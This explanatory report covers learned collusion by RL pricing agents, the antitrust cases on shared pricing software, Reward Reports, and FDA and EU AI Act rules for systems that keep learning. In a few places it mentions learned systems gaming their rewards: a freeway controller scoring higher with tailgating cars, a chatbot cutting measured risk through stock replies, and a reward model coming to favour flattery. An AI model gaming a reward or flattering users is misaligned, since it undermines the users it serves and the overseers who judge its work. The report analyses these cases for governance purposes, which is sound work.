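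4 − 4(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵)

This is about −13.2 if the discount factor γ is 0.95, so the agent earns more by keeping its price high. If γ is 0.35, it is about +1.9, and undercutting is more profitable. The profit gain in the experiment also fell to 16% when γ was 0.35, and rounding to the 15 available prices could explain most of the remaining gain. A designer's choice of discount factor can therefore affect what customers pay.

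In a typical setting, the agents needed 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years at five minutes a round, though prices began to rise much earlier. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

### Whether the agents punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues interpret the response to a price cut as a punishment that sustains collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and again found high prices. A forced one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one agent to *raise* its price, the other agent cut its own in much the same way in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, which is hard to explain as punishment for charging too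 little.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then froze the policy of each agent's partner and calculated the most profitable response to it. This response earned 17.5% more on average than the agent's learned policy, so the partner's reactions were not enough to make undercutting unprofitable. The agents had never tried the more profitable plan. They also responded poorly to an opponent that did punish undercutting. The researchers programmed this opponent to charge a high price until someone undercut it, then switch permanently to the competitive price. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents had undercut it.

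Calvano and colleagues argue that threats keep the prices high. They point out that after a small price cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which they would not expect if the agents were merely drifting back to a resting point. Yet in 92% of their own sessions, prices returned to the same level from every possible starting point. The experiments are strong evidence that such agents can overcharge, but no longer good evidence that threats are the reason.

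*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a method called CURB to prevent collusion by targeting the threats of punishment thought to sustain it. Removing these threats may not lower prices if they stay high because agents have stopped exploring.

### Evidence from real markets

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in their pricing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues had estimated the rise at 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. This pattern suggests weaker competition, because if the software only helped stations estimate demand, one would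 expect a station that adopted it alone to benefit too.

One study of pricing software does not show that RL agents taught themselves to collude, because the researchers could not see the software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites pricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with collusion, but notes that economists still disagree about whether the simulated results reflect coordination or too little exploration. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that agents using neural networks sometimes learned to collude faster than Q-learning agents, but leaves open whether companies' software learns by similar trial and error. There is therefore good evidence that pricing software can raise prices, but much less evidence that RL is the cause.

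### The law when nobody agreed to collude

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits *agreements* that unreasonably restrain trade. If two companies' agents separately learn to charge 1.78 instead of 1.47, the companies have made no agreement, so their customers may pay about 21% more without a remedy under that section. European law similarly requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

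The recent American cases concern something different, which is competitors using the same pricing software. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* describes an emerging consensus that the outcome depends on whether the software pools rivals' private data:

| Case | What customers alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage, Tennessee, 2023 | Software pooled landlords' private data to recommend rents | Court let the claims proceed |
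| Gibson, Ninth Circuit, 2025 | Las Vegas hotels used the same software, with no allegation of pooled data | Appeal court upheld the dismissal |
| Cornish-Adebiyi, Third Circuit, July 2026 | Software used Atlantic City hotels' private prices and occupancy to recommend rates | Appeal court revived the case |

The two appeal courts disagree less than their results suggest. According to Mondaq's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, the Ninth Circuit said its analysis "might change" if the software provider had shared the hotels' confidential information. The Third Circuit made no finding about how the software works, and decided only that the allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue.

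In the Atlantic City case, the hotels argued that their staff could reject any recommended price. According to Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, the court was unpersuaded because the hotels allegedly accepted about 90% of the recommendations, needed a special override to refuse one and received scores for how often they did so. Like the doctor who accepts advice blindly, a manager who finds it hard to reject a price may have little real control.

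The Department of Justice has taken a similar position on data. Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* describes a proposed settlement that would stop a large apartment manager from using pricing tools that draw on competitors' private information. The department maintains that it doesn't need evidence of direct communication between competitors.

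Some lawyers distinguish between using rivals' data to train a model and using it to recommend a price. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* finds this distinction reflected in the Justice Department's RealPage settlements. The distinction is harder to apply to an agent that keeps learning, because yesterday's market data both update its policy and help set today's price.

None of these developments clearly covers separate agents that learn from public prices. Mondaq's *What Happens In Vegas Stays In Vegas* suggests a "Bob test", which asks whether a practice would be anticompetitive if a person called Bob did it. It would be anticompetitive for Bob to collect every hotel's private bookings and tell each one what to charge. But shopkeepers who watch each other's window displays and independently decide against a price war are usually acting lawfully, and the test would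 treat their agents the same way. The best argument for a stricter rule is that agents may avoid price wars without an agreement more reliably than people do, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct comparison between the two.

They do see one advantage for regulators, who can demand a company's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated market, something nobody could do with a human manager.

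### What a designer can fairly be expected to foresee

Designers can't be expected to predict everything an agent will learn, but they should know what follows from the specification by simple arithmetic, such as the half-hour wait for a lift, and what researchers have already reported about similar agents. The maker of a pricing agent could perhaps have been surprised in 2004 that it learned to overcharge, but surprise has been a much weaker excuse since 2020.

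Designers should also know what a reasonable test would have told them. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a simulation of the lifts costs $5,000 and has a 10% chance of letting the maker find and prevent a fault that would cost passengers $200,000. The expected saving is $20,000, so the maker should run the simulation. For pricing agents, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest tests that need no access to a rival's software, such as freezing an agent and running it against unfamiliar partners and simple scripted opponents. A company can compare the resulting prices with the competitive level, though it has little incentive to act if it finds that it is earning too much.

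Nobody can apply Hand's formula to a harm they have not imagined, because they cannot estimate its probability. But a designer can sometimes limit a harm without foreseeing its cause. For example, a rule that overrides the learned policy could send the next available lift to anyone who has waited more than three minutes, including the executive on the 34th floor.

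## Documentation and regulation for systems that keep learning

It is hard to judge what a designer should have foreseen if nobody recorded what they expected. Gilbert and colleagues propose the *Reward Report* for this purpose. Developers use it to state what a system optimises and why, and revisit it as they learn how the system behaves in use. The report suits any system that developers keep retraining, including a classifier.

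### What goes into a Reward Report

| Part | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the reward applies and whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal and horizon, why learning beats a fixed rule, which measures are in the reward, which are only for oversight, and known cases of reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom it affects and how they can contest its decisions |
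| Implementation | How the developer built and weighted the reward, how often the system retrains and which outside changes the model ignores |
| Evaluation | Tests before release, how well they predict behaviour in use, and any surprises since |
| System maintenance | When the next review is due, what would trigger an earlier one, and a log of changes and lessons |

For the video app, the developer would list watch time among the measures in the reward. The share of conspiracy videos could be an oversight measure, and the developer would have to explain why it is not in the reward. They would also list creators' responses to the app among the outside changes that the model leaves out.

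Gilbert and colleagues suggest holding an early review when a measure crosses a safety threshold or when a group with the power to require an audit demands it. In the earlier example, conspiracy videos rose from 5% to 25% of viewing over six months. If the rise was steady and the threshold was 10%, the developer would have had to reopen the report after about six weeks.

A developer could instead reissue a model card with every version. Gilbert and colleagues object that a model card does not record why the developer chose a learning system, what they expected of it or what evidence would prove them wrong. Suppose the app's developer raises the discount factor in March and predicts that sensational clips will fall from 20% of viewing to 10%, but in June the share is 18%. Two model cards might contain both measured figures, but only the log in a Reward Report prompts the developer to write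 down the prediction and explain why it was wrong.

Publishing the reward also lets outsiders check it. One sample report imagines an RL system that coordinates automated cars near a freeway exit in California. Its reward, with the report's numbers filled in, is

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σᵢ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

where v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second and hᵢ is the gap, in seconds, between automated car i and the car ahead. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and every gap is at least one second, the reward is 20. If it moves at 21 and ten automated cars follow at half a second, the reward is 21 − 0.5 = 20.5. The agent therefore prefers ten cars driving too close together to a slightly slower road, unless the tailgating causes a collision, which ends the simulated run.

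The sample report also shows how the log works. In its imagined history, the system did worse on the road than in simulation, which led to a technical review. The developers found that the simulated 500-metre stretch of road was too short for stop-and-go traffic to form, and extended it to 800 metres. The oversight measures include the longest time any vehicle spends in the area, so they would reveal a half-hour wait like the one in the lift example, which was not visible in the average.

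### The report on BlenderBot 3

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and planned to improve it using feedback from its users. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report on the chatbot while in contact with Meta's designers.

The user feedback in the report is limited evidence of how helpful the chatbot was. Users gave a thumbs-up to only about 4% of the larger model's messages and flagged about 1% as off topic. Most of the rest got no reaction. People may react only to very good or very bad messages, so the chatbot could be much less helpful than the feedback suggests. Paid testers provided further evidence, but their conversations lasted only 15 messages.

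The report is less clear about what the chatbot optimises. One part lists users' votes among the performance measures, while another describes the reward as minimising safety risk. These goals can conflict. The chatbot gives a stock reply when it detects an unsafe topic, so it could lower its measured risk by giving stock replies more often, which would probably annoy users. Readers cannot tell from the report how Meta would weigh users' approval against safety.

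Other entries show gaps. Users could contest a message only by voting it down or writing to the project's code repository. Meta had not published a retraining schedule or defined any event that would trigger a review. Gilbert and colleagues left the fields on measurement and engineering tricks blank, but they were outsiders, so a blank field does not prove that Meta had no answer.

Meta had not updated the chatbot by January 2023, so the log had no changes to record. The example shows that the template can expose missing decisions, but it does not test the template's main advantage over a model card, which is that it records how a system changes. The freeway report includes such a record, but the changes in it are imaginary.

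### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators long avoided the problem of changing systems by approving fixed ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2019 that the AI devices it had cleared typically had "locked" algorithms. A company that wanted to retrain one in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness had to apply again.

Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

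- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the company intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

A company that follows its approved plan can release these changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

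The plan for a sepsis dosing aid that learns from hospital records might allow monthly retraining but fix the reward, the patient data the aid uses and the maximum dose. The protocol might also let the company release a new policy if mortality is no more than half a percentage point higher than under the previous one. Twelve updates could then raise mortality from 20% to 26% without breaking the rule. The protocol should therefore compare each version with the one the FDA originally approved.

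Even then, the company could not detect such a small difference. With 1,000 patients on each version and mortality of about 20%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 3.5 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point would take almost 50,000 patients per version.

The results also arrive late. If the outcome is survival after 90 days, the company will not have complete results for January's policy until 1 May, when it is due to release the fifth version. The company could update less often, or use faster measures such as blood pressure and accept that these can improve while survival gets worse. A change control plan can make a company face this choice before approval, but monthly updates are still hard to justify if complete results take four months.

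### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also allows changes planned in advance. Its strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Before selling one, the provider needs a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against those requirements.

A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them beforehand and described them in the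 technical documentation.

That documentation overlaps with a Reward Report. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, providers must state "what the system is designed to optimise for", along with their main design choices, assumptions and trade-offs. They must also describe planned changes, changes made during the system's life and how they will monitor it after sale. But a provider might say the system optimises for "patient survival" and leave out the discount factor. In the vasopressin study described earlier, discounting helped a patient who died after 44 hours score higher than one who left intensive care alive.

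The table shows how the two sets of rules would probably apply to the dosing aid:

| Monthly change | FDA plan | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| New policy within the planned limits | No new application | No new assessment |
| Reward also favours shorter hospital stays | New application likely, unless the plan allows it | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected |
| Use extended from adults to children | New application likely | New assessment if unplanned, because the purpose changes |
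| Planned retraining doubles the doses for older patients | Depends on the limits in the plan | Depends on the limits in the documentation |

The doubled doses are the hardest case because the company planned the retraining but not the result. If the company documents only that doses will change as new data arrive, it could argue that it planned any result. The exemption protects patients only if regulators require limits on what the new policy may do, such as a maximum change in each age group's average dose.

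### Feedback loops and monitoring after sale

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the AI Act's rule on feedback loops. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must, as far as they can, prevent "possibly biased outputs" from affecting the data the system later receives. They must also take measures against any loops that remain.

The dosing aid would create such a loop. Suppose doctors choose doses A and B equally often, and the aid then recommends A. If they start choosing A 90% of the time, 1,000 decisions produce 100 records of dose B instead of 500. The next policy is trained on much less evidence about whether B would have been better. The provider could record which doses followed the aid's advice and keep older records in the training data.

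It is unclear whether the rule covers this case. If "biased" means systematically wrong, the rule probably applies, but if it means discriminatory, a loop that harms all patients equally might not count. The rule also leaves out frozen systems, which can create loops too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback from a model's outputs to its inputs as one cause of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later meets. If a company argued that each monthly version is frozen and so does not "continue to learn", it would risk losing the explicit exemption for planned changes, which also covers systems that continue to learn.

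Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale. *Article 72*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, requires them to evaluate compliance throughout a system's life and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. For example, if another program decides when to order blood tests, a change to that program could alter the dosing aid's data. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page links monitoring to the risks of systems that keep learning after sale.

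### The revised timetable

None of the high-risk requirements above applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

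The regulation also removed the Commission's duty to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A voluntary template lets a hospital supplier and a bank monitor different things, but makes their plans harder to compare. The regulation recognises learning as a separate technical field. Organisations that apply to carry out assessments must specify which types of AI they cover, and one type is systems that learn from their environment.

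High-risk systems already on sale when the EU AI Act's requirements start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warns in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system sold before the deadline could stay outside the rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

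This exemption is particularly hard to apply to a system that learns. Suppose the company starts selling its dosing aid in July 2028 and updates it every month. It could argue that the design (the reward, the inputs and the learning method) never changes, even though the policy might recommend completely different doses by 2031. The Act's original preamble treats a significant design change as equivalent to a substantial modification. A regulator could therefore reply that no assessment under the Act approved the updates in advance, so the first update that affects compliance brings the aid under the rules. The text does not settle which argument is right.

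The rules for medical devices may change again. The 2026 regulation lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law gives equal protection. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, the Commission also proposed in December 2025 to make medical device law the main regime for devices that use AI.

### Legal routes to a system's objective

The high-risk rules do not cover the video app, because Annex III does not list entertainment recommenders. In a white paper, Gilbert and colleagues look to antitrust, tort and administrative law for ways to examine what such systems optimise. They propose that courts and agencies develop new forms of three standards: the rule of reason, foreseeability and interoperability.

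Under the *rule of reason* in American antitrust law, courts weigh a practice's harm to competition against its benefits, and may ask whether a less harmful practice would bring the same benefits. Suppose a dominant video platform trains its recommender with a long horizon, and the recommender learns to keep creators from moving to rivals. The platform could argue that the long horizon gives viewers better videos. A court could then ask whether a shorter horizon would have served viewers as well, and a record of the alternatives the platform tested would help the court decide.

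Foreseeability matters in tort law, under which people sue for harm. A Reward Report that lists a known failure is strong evidence that the developer foresaw it, which gives companies a reason to write as little as possible. Courts can reduce this incentive by treating a failure to investigate as negligent too. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the reward. A company that refuses faces a presumption that its product was defective.

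Under administrative law, American agencies publish many proposed rules and invite comments before adopting them. A city that buys an RL system to control traffic lights could do the same with the system's proposed reward. Residents might notice that the reward counts cars but not pedestrians. Cities could also require *interoperability*, which means that different systems can work together. If a city requires automated cars to understand hand signals and share data in a common format, it is less likely to end up rebuilding its roads around one company's sensors.

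Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and agencies can set conditions only where they have authority. Lawsuits and regulation are therefore more useful for forcing disclosure in particular disputes than for checking every update.

### Secrecy and paperwork

Companies will resist publishing their rewards, both to protect trade secrets and because creators who know exactly how a recommender scores videos can make videos that exploit the formula. A company could instead publish what it rewards and penalises but give the exact weights only to a regulator. The weights need outside scrutiny because a penalty of 1,000 for crashing a car reflects very different priorities from a penalty of 1,000,000.

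European law already provides for confidential access. Providers keep the Act's technical documentation for the authorities but do not have to publish it. Under the 2026 regulation, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request it through the market surveillance authority. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to assess the risks of their recommenders and pay for independent audits. The 2026 regulation makes those assessments and audits the starting point for examining AI systems built into such platforms.

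Some developers also voluntarily disclose parts of a reward. The makers of Cursor published a simplified reward for code suggestions, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex described rewarding the model for leaving a user's conflicting edits alone. These disclosures are much less complete than a Reward Report, but they show that a company can describe some of what it rewards without releasing its code.

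A more serious worry is that disclosure becomes a formality. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) compares AI documents with the environmental impact statements that American agencies have written since the 1970s, which often justified projects instead of holding anyone to account for their effects. Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms relies on yes/no questions and asks little about how a design might cause harm. China requires companies to describe their algorithms in more detail, but researchers who read part of Weibo's filing on its "hot search" list found it so general that an outsider could have guessed the contents.

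Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The researchers could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

Agencies had to respond to every public comment on the environmental statements, a strength that most AI documents lack. This opened up decisions that agencies had previously made in private. Responding takes a lot of work; one 2020 project received about 59,000 comments. Mehta and colleagues criticise Reward Reports for not tracking performance over time. They suggest sorting users' complaints by standard measures, such as accuracy and bias, and using the results to update the reports. Their criticism carries weight because Mehta helped write the Reward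 Report on BlenderBot 3 and Gilbert, a co-author, helped create the format.

Standard measures would make complaints easier to count, but could miss a new kind of harm that fits none of the categories. A better way to prevent empty paperwork is to require a specific action when a measure crosses a set threshold. If the dosing aid's plan requires the company to return to the previous policy when mortality passes 23%, an inspector can check whether it did.

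### Learned rewards and effects outside the system

A reward learned from people's choices may be a neural network with billions of parameters, which the developer cannot write down as a readable formula. The developer can still document who made the comparisons, what instructions they received, and how the training treated disagreements. The developer can also test the reward model directly, for example by showing it 200 pairs of equally accurate replies in which one reply flatters the user. If the model prefers the flattering reply in 110 pairs before an update and 150 afterwards, the developer can report that it now favors flattery more often, although such tests cover only the preferences that someone thought to check.

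Developers also cannot document effects they do not measure. The oversight measures in the freeway report cover the traffic the system manages but not cars on nearby residential streets, which the city would have to count. For the dosing aid, a national register could show whether survivors suffered kidney damage or disability after leaving hospital. A regulator could use such outside figures to trigger a review of the report, so that the company does not control all the evidence about its own system.

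Outside data may show that something has changed without showing why. If kidney damage rises after an update, the cause could be the new policy or a different mix of patients. The company could release each update to a random half of its hospitals and wait before giving it to the rest, which would make the comparison much fairer. But each update would then be an experiment on patients, which raises questions of review and consent.
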